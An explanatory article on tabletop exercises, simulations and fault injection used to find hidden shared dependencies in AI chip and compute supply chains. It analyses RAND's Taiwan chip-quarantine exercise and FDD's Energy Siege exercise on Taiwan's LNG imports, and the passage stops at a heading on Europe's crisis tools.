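# Exercises that search for hidden shared dependencies in AI compute and chip supply

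## Shared dependencies and the exercises that look for them

The largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on a long chain of factories, power lines and software services, and few of the people who operate one part of it know the rest well. A hidden dependency is something a system needs to work or recover that its operators have not recorded or do not know about. Governments, companies and research institutes look for them by rehearsing failures. They discuss a fictional crisis with the people who would handle it, simulate one on a computer, or deliberately break part of a system and watch what happens. Most of the methods and vocabulary come from emergency management and reliability engineering and are older than the AI industry's interest in them.

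### From chip design to cloud software

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips with specialist software bought from a handful of vendors, and pay another company to make them. For the most advanced chips, that company is usually TSMC, in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers in a process that takes many hundreds of steps over several months, using a type of lithography machine that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds.

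The processor needs very fast memory next to it to be of much use for AI. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant then mounts the memory and processor side by side on a common base. Few plants can do this at the level required, and a shortage of packaging capacity delays finished chips just as a shortage of wafers would.

Server makers combine the packaged chips with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies, and data-center operators fill whole halls with the servers. A training cluster is thousands of linked AI chips used together to train one model. The building around it draws power from the grid through substations and transformers, usually with batteries and diesel generators as backup, and needs pumps and chillers to remove heat. Fiber-optic cables connect it to the outside. The cloud's control software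 checks who may log in, assigns machines to jobs, looks up network addresses and sends out configuration changes.

Operators tend to know only the suppliers and customers they deal with directly. Argonne National Laboratory's *Analysis of Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies* sorts dependencies into upstream, internal and downstream ones, and for AI the upstream ones extend through a long chain of companies. A customer who rents computing from two cloud providers for safety may not know that both rely on the same login software or wait in the same queue for replacement electrical transformers. *Critical Foundations*, a US commission's report from the 1990s, warned that technical complexity could hide such dependencies until a major failure, as the handbook chapter *System and Sector Interdependencies* recounts.

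### Common-cause and cascading failure

In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent parts fail because of one shared cause. Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure* gives the example of a collapsed bridge that blocks ships and road traffic and also cuts the gas, power and telephone lines it carried. In a cascading failure, one part's failure makes others fail in turn. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, gives the example of electricity that feeds communications systems, which then serve water systems. Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* adds that cascades are dangerous because each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely.

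Xie, Lundteigen and Liu (2018), in *Common cause failures and cascading failures in technical systems*, note that power engineers use "cascading" for a series of component failures inside one grid, which differs from the usage in infrastructure studies. Whether a failure counts as common-cause or cascading can also depend on where one draws the system boundary. If two data centers depend on one substation and it burns down, their owners see a common-cause failure, while the utility, which counts the substation as part of the system, sees a short cascade. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Protecting against a shared cause requires a second source that is truly separate, while a cascade can also be stopped partway by a circuit breaker, a battery or a warehouse of spare parts.

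A shared cause can make simultaneous failures much more common. Suppose a hypothetical company runs two data centers and each fails in 1% of months. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same month with probability 0.01 × 0.01, which is 0.01% of months, or about once in 830 years. Now suppose half of each site's failures come from one shared cause, such as an outage of a login service that both sites use. That cause occurs in 0.5% of months and takes down both sites each time. The other half of the failures coincide only by chance, which adds 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%. Both sites then fail together in just over 0.5% of months, or about once in 17 years, which is some 50 times as often as in the independent case.

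In general, if *p* is the chance that a site fails in a given month and *β* is the share of its failures that come from the shared cause, then

P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

Reliability engineers call this kind of calculation a beta model. For three sites the square becomes a cube. With *p* at 1%:

| Share of failures from the shared cause | Two sites: both fail | Three sites: all fail |
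|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% of months | 0.0001% of months |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Even a 1% share doubles the rate at which both sites fail together. A third site cuts the risk a hundredfold when failures are independent, but makes almost no difference in the bottom row. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Common causes of failure*, the international standard ISO 12489 also warns that in practice engineers cannot keep reducing a system's chance of failure just by adding redundant units. The safety consultancy exida cites field studies, mainly from the nuclear industries, in which redundant systems fell short of their calculated reliability. It also cites a power outage on the Outer Banks of North Carolina that began when a single steel casing went through the cables.

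The model is crude, since a real shared cause might spare one of the sites. But in every row of the table each site fails in exactly 1% of months, so the owner can't tell from either site's outage log alone which row applies. The owner could compare the two logs and wait for outages to coincide, but even in the worst row the first coincidence takes 17 years on average, so finding out sooner requires searching for shared dependencies directly.

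### Physical, digital, geographic and organizational dependencies

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) provides a much-cited framework for what to look for. The paper, which followed events such as the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite, covers infrastructure in general and sorts the links between infrastructures into four classes. Penn State World Campus reprints the definitions in a course on health care systems.

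A physical dependency exists where one system needs the material output of another, as a coal-fired power station needs the railway to deliver its coal. Packaging plants depend on memory chips in this way, and data centers depend on electricity. A cyber dependency exists where a system's state depends on information sent through an information network, as in the computerized control of power grids and railcars. A computing cluster has a cyber dependency on a distant server if it cannot start a job until that server approves the login.

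Systems can be geographically dependent without affecting one another. Rinaldi and his co-authors describe an electrical line and a fiber-optic cable that run under the same bridge. Neither depends on the other or on the traffic overhead, but damage to the bridge can cut both. Geographic dependencies therefore lead to common-cause failures almost by definition, whereas physical and digital dependencies can also let a failure cascade from one system to another.

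Their fourth class, logical dependency, covers any link that is not physical, cyber or geographic. In their example, cheap gasoline sends more vacationers onto the highways, an effect that works through human decisions. In AI infrastructure, most logical dependencies are organizational. For instance, two data-center operators may count on the same repair contractor in an emergency, or on export licenses from the same government office. Each operator's emergency plan can be sensible on its own and still fail if the other operator calls the contractor first.

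The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), at George Mason University, observed that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links, give less attention to geographic ones, and tend to neglect logical ones. This is unfortunate because organizational dependencies seem the most likely to stay hidden. An engineer can trace a pipe or a cable, but finding two companies' separate assumptions about one contractor requires asking both companies. The classes also overlap. A single login service might be a digital dependency for the cluster and also an organizational one for the company, if only one team knows how to restart it.

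### Three families of method

Suppose the two data centers in the earlier example share a login service that the company's documents do not mention. How might anyone find out?

One way to look for shared dependencies is a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which people say how they would respond to an unfolding fictional crisis. The organizers learn what people believe. For example, the manager of the first site might say that in an outage she would move the work to the second, and a network engineer might object that logins at the second site go through the first. Knowledge of a dependency is often split between people like this in large organizations, and tabletop exercises are good at combining it. However, they can't reveal a dependency if nobody in the room knows the missing part.

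The exercises mostly take people's time, including that of senior people, and only a small part of that time is on record. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs a national exercise program, estimated in a Federal Register notice (2026) that state, local and tribal governments spend 14,458 hours and about $1.28 million a year on three of the program's standard forms, for 471 submissions. That is about 31 hours of paperwork per submission, not including the exercises themselves.

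The second family of exercises is computer simulation. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the federal guidance on exercises, defines a model as a representation of a system at a point in time or space, and a simulation as one or more models run over time. Analysts delete a supplier, a port or a power line from the model and compute what follows, for example the time to survive (how long demand can still be met after a site or supplier fails). The result may be quite different from what anyone expected, because a computer can follow thousands of known links at once and a person cannot. Collecting the data is expensive, and companies regard much of it as confidential, but each additional run costs little. A simulation also has a blind spot similar to the tabletop's. If no one entered the shared login service into the model, both sites will keep working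 in every run.

The third method, fault injection, means deliberately breaking part of a real or test system to see what else fails. For example, engineers might block the login service for ten minutes. If the second site stops accepting work, they have found the dependency, even if nobody suspected it. This is the strongest evidence of the three because it comes from observing what the system does. It takes engineering effort, and on a live system it risks an outage for customers. A company can also break only what it controls, so it cannot use this method to find out which clusters would run out of chips if Taiwan's ports closed. And a ten-minute fault will not reveal dependencies that matter only after three weeks, such as fuel or spare parts.

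So the methods that can cover a whole supply chain rely most on what people already know, and the only method that doesn't works only within or near the organizer's own operations. Organizers can combine these methods. FEMA encourages planners to use models and simulations in discussions as well as in field exercises, which at least replaces some of the players' guesses with calculated estimates.

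### How a tabletop exercise runs

FEMA's all-hazards guidance gives the fullest public account of the procedure. It divides exercises into those based on discussion (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) and those based on operations, which range from a drill of one function to a full-scale exercise that deploys people and equipment. A game, unlike a tabletop exercise, has rules and often two or more teams. Exercises on policy questions often combine tabletop and game formats. In these, the organizers form a white cell, which introduces events and judges the results of the players' actions, and a red cell of players may act as the adversary and choose their own moves.

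**Objectives.** Planners first decide what they want to learn. Under FEMA's guidance, each objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In FEMA's own example, city staff issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification. A cluster operator might test whether staff could restart a training job at the second site within four hours, using only the written recovery plan. Howard Foard, who directs wargaming at the consultancy Booz Allen, told IT Brew that he first asks clients why they want an exercise. Another practitioner in the same article complained that people who skip this question end up playing a role-playing game about information security.

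Objectives matter especially for finding hidden dependencies, because evaluators later write their findings against those objectives. An exercise whose only objective is to test press statements may well reveal a shared login service, but only by luck, and perhaps no one will write it down.

**Planning team.** A team drawn from the participating organizations prepares the exercise in up to five kinds of planning meeting, though small exercises need fewer. Its members usually do not play, since they know what is coming. The team therefore has to decide whether to include the engineers who understand the system best, who usually cannot play if they help write the scenario but cannot correct others' mistakes if they are left out.

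The team chooses the scenario only after it has set the objectives. The scenario has to be plausible and challenging, and it consists of a general story, the conditions that let players show what they can do, and technical details such as the time and the damage. Subject-matter experts check it. In a search for dependencies, the technical details need the most care because they determine which systems have failed and which still work. If the planners wrongly believe that the second site can run alone, they will write that mistake into the scenario.

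**Play.** A facilitator presents the opening situation and then a series of problems, which the players discuss together or in smaller groups. FEMA asks for an experienced facilitator and a no-fault environment, in which people can admit that they do not know something. As the story advances, the players receive new pieces of scenario information, called injects. FEMA formally defines injects only for operations-based exercises, but organizers of tabletop exercises routinely use them too. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) lists emails, alerts from detection systems, reports and breaking news as examples. Injects also let a group work through an incident lasting several weeks in a few hours.

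In FEMA's format for larger exercises, each entry in the list of events gives the scenario time, the supposed sender, the recipient, the message, the response the planners expect and the objective it serves. If the players do not respond as expected, the controllers can send another inject to prompt them. In a search for hidden dependencies, the unexpected response is often the interesting one, and a quick prompt may hide it. For example, if the players cannot agree on how to reach the second site, it would be a mistake to prompt them too soon.

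Good injects take away something that people rely on without thinking. A consultant who runs exercises for utilities told Hurley that her injects range from a chief information officer stuck in an elevator to a cyberattack during a storm. Foard worried that the systems people would use to coordinate their response might also be down.

Organizers' instructions to players also matter. In its template for a players' manual, Missouri's emergency management agency, SEMA, asks players to assume that the scenario is plausible and that events occur as presented, and it ranks identifying issues below suggesting solutions. Those rules are reasonable for keeping a discussion moving but nearly the opposite of what is needed to find dependencies. A player may help most by saying that the scenario could not happen that way because something else would have failed first.

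Vykopal and colleagues ran 25 exercises with 743 participants between 2024 and 2026. They concluded that designers who relied on intuition tended to cover topics that interested them and miss the gaps participants actually had. Most participants were students, so this is evidence about teaching more than about critical infrastructure. But a planning team of chip experts could make a similar mistake by designing an excellent chip shortage scenario and overlooking login systems.

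**Hotwash and evaluation.** Right after the exercise, the participants hold a hotwash, a short meeting about what went well and what did not. The organizers and evaluators then hold their own debrief. The evaluators compare what happened with what the plans called for. Where the two differ, they look for the root cause by asking why the action failed, then what caused that, and so on. For example, they might trace a team's failure to restart a job to a login failure, and that to a shared service.

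An **after-action report** records in writing what the exercise found and what should change. FEMA's version comes with an improvement plan. The participating organizations meet to review a draft, where they try to agree on the findings and give each corrective action an owner and a deadline. FEMA then wants them to track every action until it is complete and check afterwards that it worked. For a shared login service, the obvious corrective action would be a second login system. Another exercise could examine whether the second system is really separate, but it would be better to have someone with permission switch off the first one and see whether the second still works.

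## RAND's exercise on a quarantine of Taiwan's chip exports

The AI industry's dependence on chip factories in Taiwan is well known, but the people who would have to manage a failure of that supply may still know little about the dependence. In 2022 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, completed a tabletop exercise on the subject with players from the US executive and legislative branches and from industries that rely on semiconductors. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the players reacted when China quarantined the island in the exercise's scenario.

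### Three separate teams

The players formed an executive, a legislative and an industry team, which together represented the American side. RAND's facilitators, acting as the white cell, introduced each scenario and then put the teams in separate rooms to imitate how poorly such institutions often communicate. Each team received a decision tree that showed the scripted events up to the point where it had to act and listed some possible responses suited to its powers, which the players were free to ignore. Once each team had agreed on a course of action, the teams met again and a representative of each briefed the others. The white cell then withdrew to judge whether the actions would have worked.

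Because industry players were separated from officials, they had to commit themselves before they heard what the officials wanted, which made disagreements easy to see. But tabletop exercises work by combining what different people know, and Martin and colleagues acknowledge that companies may understand their own supply chains. The industry players may well have had some of the information that the officials lacked.

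### Peaceful unification

Both scenarios start in 2025, when China demands that Taiwan give up self-government. Chinese forces inspect all cargo that enters or leaves the island by air or sea. Most goods still get through, but China forbids Taiwan to export high-end chips to the United States. The scenarios differ in what Taiwan does next.

In the first, Taiwan's leaders agree to unification after a year of debate. Chinese troops occupy the island, and Chinese officials gradually take control of TSMC's fabs (chip factories) without interrupting production. China's share of the world's high-end logic chips, the processors that do the computing, rises from 2% to 43%. But skilled workers begin to flee Taiwan, and its intellectual property agreements with Western companies collapse. The players' only decision was how to respond to the workers' departure.

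The government teams saw a major threat to US security and wanted strong, immediate action, such as restricting the flow of intellectual property to the fabs. Some players looked for military responses, although Taiwan had yielded without a fight. The industry team wanted business as usual. Its members thought they would eventually need other suppliers, but for now they worried more about hasty action by their own government than about Chinese ownership of TSMC. They also opposed easier immigration for Taiwanese engineers, because they wanted the fabs to keep a stable workforce.

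An AI company would have had the same reason to side with industry, since chip shipments continue in this scenario. RAND's organizers concluded that the government teams' proposals would not have reduced the country's vulnerability in the near term anyway, because nobody had built alternative fabs beforehand.

### Contested unification

In the second scenario, Taiwan refuses to unify but tries to avoid war. It orders its forces to stand down, expels foreign troops and asks the United States not to intervene. It also stops all exports of high-end logic chips, hoping to appease China without damaging relations with Washington too much. The teams made their first decision at this point.

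China then cuts off nearly all of Taiwan's fuel imports. Basic services continue, but chip production stops and major economies begin to collapse. Taiwan threatens to destroy its fabs if China invades. For their second decision, the players had to cope with the loss of 41% of the world's capacity for high-end logic chips and 35% for low-end ones.

This time the teams largely agreed. The industry players, who had seen government intervention as the main danger in the first scenario, now wanted the government to decide who should get the remaining chips. Martin and colleagues write that the United States has not seen this level of interference since World War II, and that no player considered central planning a good solution. The players presumably wanted rationing only as an emergency measure.

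The request exposed an organizational dependency. Companies would be waiting for officials to allocate chips, but the officials in the exercise admitted that they did not know enough to choose a course of action with confidence. They would probably need data from the same companies to allocate chips sensibly. This is arguably the exercise's most useful result for anyone looking for hidden dependencies, and it would have been hard to get from either group alone.

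### What the players discovered and what RAND had scripted

The degree of interdependence surprised many players. The government teams first wanted more analysis of the supply chain, the risks to national security and critical infrastructure, and possible remedies. Few players knew how much time and money it would take to replace Taiwan's fabs, or how hard it would be to staff the new ones.

Some officials suggested stockpiling chips or recycling old ones. RAND's organizers considered both impractical for high-end chips, since each type serves a specific product and there is no general-purpose chip to store. This argument is less convincing for AI, because a company could stockpile the processor it already uses, though the stockpile would lose value as newer processors came out.

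These reactions are evidence about what the players knew. The disaster itself is not a finding, because the organizers had written it into the scenario:

| Result | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Taiwan stops exporting high-end chips to everyone | The script |
| A fuel cut halts all chip production | The script |
| Major economies begin to collapse | The script |
| Replacement capacity takes two to five years | RAND's own estimate |
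| Officials lack the information to choose a response | The players |
| Industry fears US intervention more than Chinese ownership | The players, in the peaceful scenario |
| Industry wants the government to ration chips | The players, though RAND also lists allocation as an option for the government teams |

The economic collapse may be realistic. The National Academy of Engineering's *Reimagining Supply Chains for National Resiliency* (2025) reports that at a 2024 forum, IBM's research director Darío Gil cited an industry estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would cost the United States 11% of its GDP within eight months. But RAND did no detailed economic modeling of its own, so its exercise isn't further evidence for a collapse.

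RAND's main conclusion, that the United States had only bad options, resulted partly from the rules. The organizers excluded war, which left the players to choose between giving in to China and accepting a depression. They excluded it because other researchers had already studied a war over Taiwan at length, and because a war would probably disrupt the world economy too. But a real government could choose war, and its adversary would know that.

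The exercise also had no red cell. The white cell supplied the actions of China, Taiwan and the rest of the world as injects, because the organizers did not need an opponent to show the players the problem. So no one tried to get around the American response, and no one could object that Taiwan would never stop all its exports.

An earlier game by CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, had live teams playing both China and Taiwan. According to Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*, the Taiwan team tried to make China more dependent on TSMC and to give as many other countries as possible a stake in the island's chip industry. A team with those aims might have been reluctant to cut off every customer at once, as Taiwan does in RAND's script. The Chinese team in the CNAS game offered conditional access to China's markets and financial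 institutions, a subtler form of pressure than a fuel cut.

No one represented allied governments in RAND's exercise either. Martin and colleagues think this made the discussion less realistic but may not have changed the available responses much.

The organizers' choice of disruption also limited what anyone could discover. In a footnote, they list three others that deserve study: a Chinese cyberattack on the chip industry, an attack on Taiwan's undersea cables, and the remote disabling of fab equipment, for example by the companies that make it. Any of these might stop production even if ships and fuel arrived normally. They seem more likely than a quarantine to involve hidden dependencies. For example, a player who knows that TSMC makes nearly all advanced chips may not know that a supplier abroad can switch off its machines.

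Memory is another gap in the exercise. RAND's organizers treated memory chips as interchangeable and of secondary importance, which makes sense for their example of a flash drive. But AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, and the players had little chance to notice this dependency because both scenarios concentrated on logic chips.

Martin and colleagues say that the exercise did not produce definitive results and that the outcome depended on who took part. They do not give the number of players or say how many were surprised. They write in the report that "most" players did not immediately understand the situation, but in the online summary they write that none understood the vulnerabilities well. The weaker claim is safer, and it is enough to show that some people in relevant jobs lacked important knowledge, though not how common this is in government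 or industry.

### Why a fab cannot simply switch products

Other companies' fabs could not quickly replace Taiwan's, because a chip designer usually develops a leading-edge product together with a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. RAND's organizers give the example of a smartwatch processor that Qualcomm designed for TSMC's 4-nanometer (nm) manufacturing process. (The nanometer figure names a generation of process, and a smaller number means a newer one.) Qualcomm and TSMC worked from the start with Google, which designed the watch's operating system, and with several watchmakers, which planned products around the chip. The finished chip cannot replace the one in an Apple Watch, and engineers have refined and programmed the fab's equipment for particular products.

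Martin and colleagues conclude that a fab for one leading-edge product cannot readily make a different one, which is a little too strong because a foundry makes chips for many customers. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said TSMC was converting 5 nm equipment to produce 3 nm chips and moving capacity flexibly between its 7, 5 and 3 nm processes. But TSMC controls all of these processes and knows them well. A designer who moves to another foundry generally has to adapt the chip to a different process, test it again, and wait until enough of the chips on each wafer work.

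RAND's list of leading chip designers shows that Apple changed its main foundry from Samsung to TSMC around 2016, and that AMD left GlobalFoundries for TSMC around 2020. Neither company switched because its old foundry had suddenly stopped production, and both moves made the industry more dependent on TSMC.

A new chip design also does not add a new fab. In June 2026 OpenAI presented its first in-house AI processor, developed with Broadcom, and DIGITIMES reported that TSMC manufactures it. TSMC is also Nvidia's main foundry. If OpenAI uses both its own chips and Nvidia's to reduce its risk, a halt at TSMC would still be a common-cause failure for most of its supply.

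### How long replacement would take

Martin and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build and equip enough fabs to offset the loss of Taiwan's production. They do not show how they reached this estimate, and they call their assumptions about equipment, permits and labor optimistic. Elsewhere, they say that creating a workforce might take a generation.

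TSMC's first fab in Arizona allows a rough check. The company announced its plans in 2020, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026) reports that the fab entered commercial production in late 2024. That single fab took four to five years, with subsidies and workers from Taiwan. In a crisis, those workers might be unable to leave the island, and every country that wanted a replacement fab would be ordering lithography machines from ASML at the same time.

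On the 2026 earnings call, Wei said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new technology, build capacity and ramp up production, and that there are "no shortcuts." His figure includes development, which RAND's estimate does not, so a company that already had a suitable process would need less time. Gil thought that the United States might at best reach 20% to 30% of advanced logic capacity by the early 2030s, about a decade after Congress began subsidizing it. RAND's range therefore seems plausible for the first replacement fabs but much too short for replacing all of Taiwan's advanced production.

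The estimate also applies only to a lasting loss. In the contested scenario the fabs are still intact, and China could restore production fairly easily by letting fuel in again. The time to recover (how long a failed site or supplier needs to return to full operation) would then be the time needed to restart the fabs, which should be far shorter. If Taiwan carried out its threat to destroy them, recovery would take years. Rationing might be enough if the fabs survived, but only new fabs would help if they were destroyed, and the players could not know which case they were in.

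### Taiwan's share then and now

RAND's market shares come from an industry study published in 2021, and they depend heavily on which chips are counted. Taiwan made 41% of logic chips below 22 nm, which RAND called high-end. TSMC alone made 92% of chips at 10 nm or smaller. The leading AI processors are in the 10 nm or smaller group, so an AI company in the contested scenario would have lost much more of its supply than the 41% the players faced.

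Later figures vary for the same reason. Semiconductor Digest published TrendForce's breakdown for 2023, and SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) gives TrendForce's forecast for 2030. TrendForce's *TSMC’s Kumamoto 3nm Upgrade Highlights Overseas Output Reportedly Hitting 20% by 2028* (2026) reports an estimate by Taiwan's economics ministry.

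| Chips counted | Year | Taiwan | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm or smaller | 2021 study | 92% (TSMC alone) | Not given | Martin and colleagues |
| Below 22 nm | 2021 study | 41% | 44% including Europe | Martin and colleagues |
| 16/14 nm and newer | 2023 | 68% | 12% | Semiconductor Digest |
| "Advanced" | 2030 forecast | About 55% | About 28% | SemiMedia |
| Below 5 nm | 2030 forecast | About 85% | About 15% | TrendForce |

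The ministry's two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no share for Samsung's production in South Korea. They probably cover only TSMC's production and so overstate Taiwan's share of the world total. TrendForce once expected the US share to rise from 10% in 2024 to 22% in 2027. By March 2025 it expected the share to reach 22% only in 2030, and it later raised its 2030 forecast to 28%.

The currently available figures are cruder. Fortune (2025) put Taiwan's share of advanced chip production at more than 90%. In September 2026, an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Taiwan chip industry sees revenue soaring 40% in 2026 despite headwinds* (2026), still described Taiwan as making nearly all of the most advanced chips.

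Some advanced chip production takes place outside Taiwan. Intel put its most advanced process into mass production in Arizona in 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*, and DIGITIMES reports that Samsung is equipping a fab in Texas to make 2 nm chips. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC has moved up the start of mass production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027. If RAND repeated the exercise with current numbers, the players would have slightly more supply. But an AI company could use Intel's or Samsung's fabs quickly only if it had already adapted its chips to them.

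### Policy since the exercise

Martin and colleagues recommended better analysis of supply chains, incentives for TSMC to move some production out of Taiwan, more chipmaking in the United States and allied countries, tight regulation of equipment transfers to China, and closer cooperation with allies and industry. US policy has followed much of this, but it is hard to attribute that to the exercise because Congress was already considering the CHIPS Act, with $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, during the exercise, and TSMC had announced its Arizona fab two years earlier.

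By July 2026, TSMC had increased its U.S. investment commitment from the original $65 billion to $265 billion, for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The United States has also imposed export controls on chipmaking equipment.

Cooperation with allies has gone less smoothly. RAND's organizers wanted Washington to act as part of a multinational bloc and doubted whether it should lead one. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the US commerce secretary was promising tariffs on companies that do not make chips in the United States, while the European Union was seeking Taiwanese investment for itself.

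Taiwan has its own reasons to keep chip production at home. Its vice premier said it would be "impossible" to move 40% of the island's chipmaking capacity to the United States (I-Connect007, *Taiwan Pushes Back on U.S., Citing 40% Goal ‘Impossible’*, 2026). After TSMC's announcement in July, the government said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). TSMC is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs there over the next several years.

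New fabs abroad also help less if their wafers must go to Taiwan for packaging, because a quarantine would stop those chips too. Martin and colleagues warned that packaging would be critical to any effort to bring chipmaking back to the United States, and TSMC's latest plans for Arizona include packaging plants.

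## Exercises on Taiwan's fuel imports and Europe's chip emergency powers

RAND's organizers had scripted both the fuel cut and the halt in chip production, so their players learned little about the steps from one to the other. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security research institute in Washington, traced those steps in a tabletop exercise called Energy Siege. Two European exercises started with a disruption of chip supply, and one of them tested the legal powers that governments would use in a shortage.

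### A quarantine with a live opponent

FDD ran Energy Siege over two days in July 2025. Its full report, *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan’s Energy Lifelines* (2025), names the Taiwanese partner as the Centre for Innovative Democracy and Sustainability at National Chengchi University. FDD's earlier summary, *10 Takeaways From Simulated Attacks on Taiwan’s Energy Sector* (2025), instead names the Research Institute for Democracy, Society, and Emerging Technology. Both may have taken part.

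The five teams were China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan, and a joint team for Australia, Britain and the European Union. The players included the chief executive of Taipower, Taiwan's state-owned electricity company. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, played President Trump, and Craig Singleton, who directs FDD's China program, played China. In each scenario, every team except China first rated a list of ways China might apply pressure. The China team then announced its moves, and the others drew up responses.

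In the first scenario, Chinese coast guard patrols and pressure on fuel suppliers gradually turn into an undeclared quarantine. The other two scenarios are alternative sequels. In one, the United States escorts fuel tankers to Taiwan, and in the other it only signs a joint statement with its G7 allies.

Unlike RAND's exercise, this one had a red cell, which found a weak point that a scriptwriter might well have missed. Singleton wanted to avoid anything that looked like an act of war, so he started with Qatar, which supplies about 30% of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas (LNG). Qatar's contracts leave some flexibility over deliveries, and China is also a large long-term customer. The China team quietly asked Qatar to delay or divert some cargoes under harmless pretexts. Later it warned shipowners and insurers that they might lose access to Chinese ports if they worked with American escorts.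 Taiwan owned no LNG tankers, so it depended on these companies' willingness to sail.

These are all organizational dependencies. On a press call transcribed by FDD (2025), Singleton said he also intercepted some tankers and sent them to mainland ports. The report's tables of Chinese actions do not include that move.

### From the tanker to the fab

Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, and LNG generates almost half of its electricity. On the same call, Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral who presented the exercise with Singleton, said that about 358 LNG tankers arrive each year, or roughly one a day, and that the storage tanks hold enough for 7 to 10 days at normal rates of use. So if ten tankers in a row failed to arrive, the gas-fired power stations would run out of fuel.

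The time to survive is longer if some tankers still arrive or if the power stations burn less. Let *S* be the stock in days of normal use, *b* the rate at which the stations burn gas and *a* the rate at which it arrives, both as fractions of normal. Then

time to survive = *S* / (*b* − *a*)

Montgomery's figures give these results:

| Situation | *b* | *a* | Tanks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tankers arrive, normal use | 1 | 0 | 7 to 10 days |
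| No tankers arrive, use cut by half | 0.5 | 0 | 14 to 20 days |
| Only Qatar's 30% stops, normal use | 1 | 0.7 | 23 to 33 days |

The bottom row shows why Qatar was such an attractive target. China could create a shortage within about a month without stopping any ships, if nobody replaced the missing cargoes.

The written report puts storage at "a few weeks" instead of 7 to 10 days. Montgomery acknowledged that the Taiwanese would give a different number because they could slow their use of gas. That would explain much of the gap, but the report also says that storage lasts for weeks at normal rates of use, so the two accounts conflict. The conflict matters because the size of the stock determines how soon everything else in the exercise happens.

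Gas-fired stations make up about half of Taiwan's generating capacity, and demand on a summer day takes up 70% to 75% of total capacity. If the gas ran out, the other stations could supply at most 50% of total capacity, leaving between 29% and 33% of demand unmet. Coal stocks would last a few months. If the quarantine also covered coal, the shortage would become much worse after that.

In the scenario with American escorts, the Taiwan team had to decide who would lose power, and it gave households and essential services priority. It asked the players from the energy sector to halve electricity generation and suspended most industrial use. Those players expected to be preparing to shut export industries by day 7. Representatives of the chip industry warned of the long-term costs. Since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, an AI company abroad would in effect be competing with a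 hospital in Taipei for the same gas.

The American players had different priorities. In the scenario without escorts, their only energy plan was to supply US gas for chip production, a plan that FDD notes would have left civilians exposed.

Taiwan's plans in that scenario are hard to make sense of. Its coast guard would escort up to one LNG tanker and two coal carriers a day. One LNG tanker a day is roughly the normal rate, so there would be almost no gas shortage if the escorts worked. If they failed, the government was prepared to cut industrial power by at least 5%. A 5% cut to industry would save less than 5% of total demand, while the shortfall without gas would be around 30%. The players may have expected to lose only a little of the gas, or they may not have done the arithmetic. A simple simulation of the grid, run during the discussion, would have shown them how far a 5% cut fell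 short of replacing the gas.

FDD does not estimate the fabs' share of electricity demand or how long they would need to restart. AI chip buyers need the first number to judge whether some fabs could keep running while the rest of industry shut down, and the second to estimate how long recovery would take.

### The players' ratings and FDD's advice

Taiwan's dependence on imported gas was already well known, and Montgomery described the need for more storage as an easy lesson. The players' ratings of China's options were less predictable. The Taiwanese players, who included energy experts, generally rated their country as less vulnerable and more resilient than the foreign players did. For example, they expected sabotage of an LNG port to cause less political pressure at home, and they were less worried about a collision between a Chinese militia vessel and a tanker.

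FDD interprets this as underestimation by the Taiwanese. But the ratings only show that the groups disagreed, because FDD compared each group with the other players, not with a known outcome. The people who run the grid may know about reserves and workarounds that foreign experts don't, or they may be too used to the risk. FDD also lettered the options at least as far as Q and asked for five ratings of each, which makes at least 85 comparisons. About four would look statistically significant by chance. I would not be surprised if the overall pattern is real, but the results for individual options are weak evidence.

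FDD's own staff played China and also interpreted the results, and some of FDD's advice matches what the American team wanted in the game. FDD recommends that Taiwan buy more US gas. The American players thought they could arrange replacement cargoes within 24 to 72 hours, but a tanker would still have to reach Taiwan before the island's stored gas ran out. FDD also suggests that TSMC sign its own long-term contracts for US gas. Those contracts would help if Qatar stopped delivering, but they would not protect TSMC against a common-cause failure at Taiwan's three main LNG terminals, which are close together on the west coast and would presumably handle TSMC's gas too.

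### Europe's crisis tools

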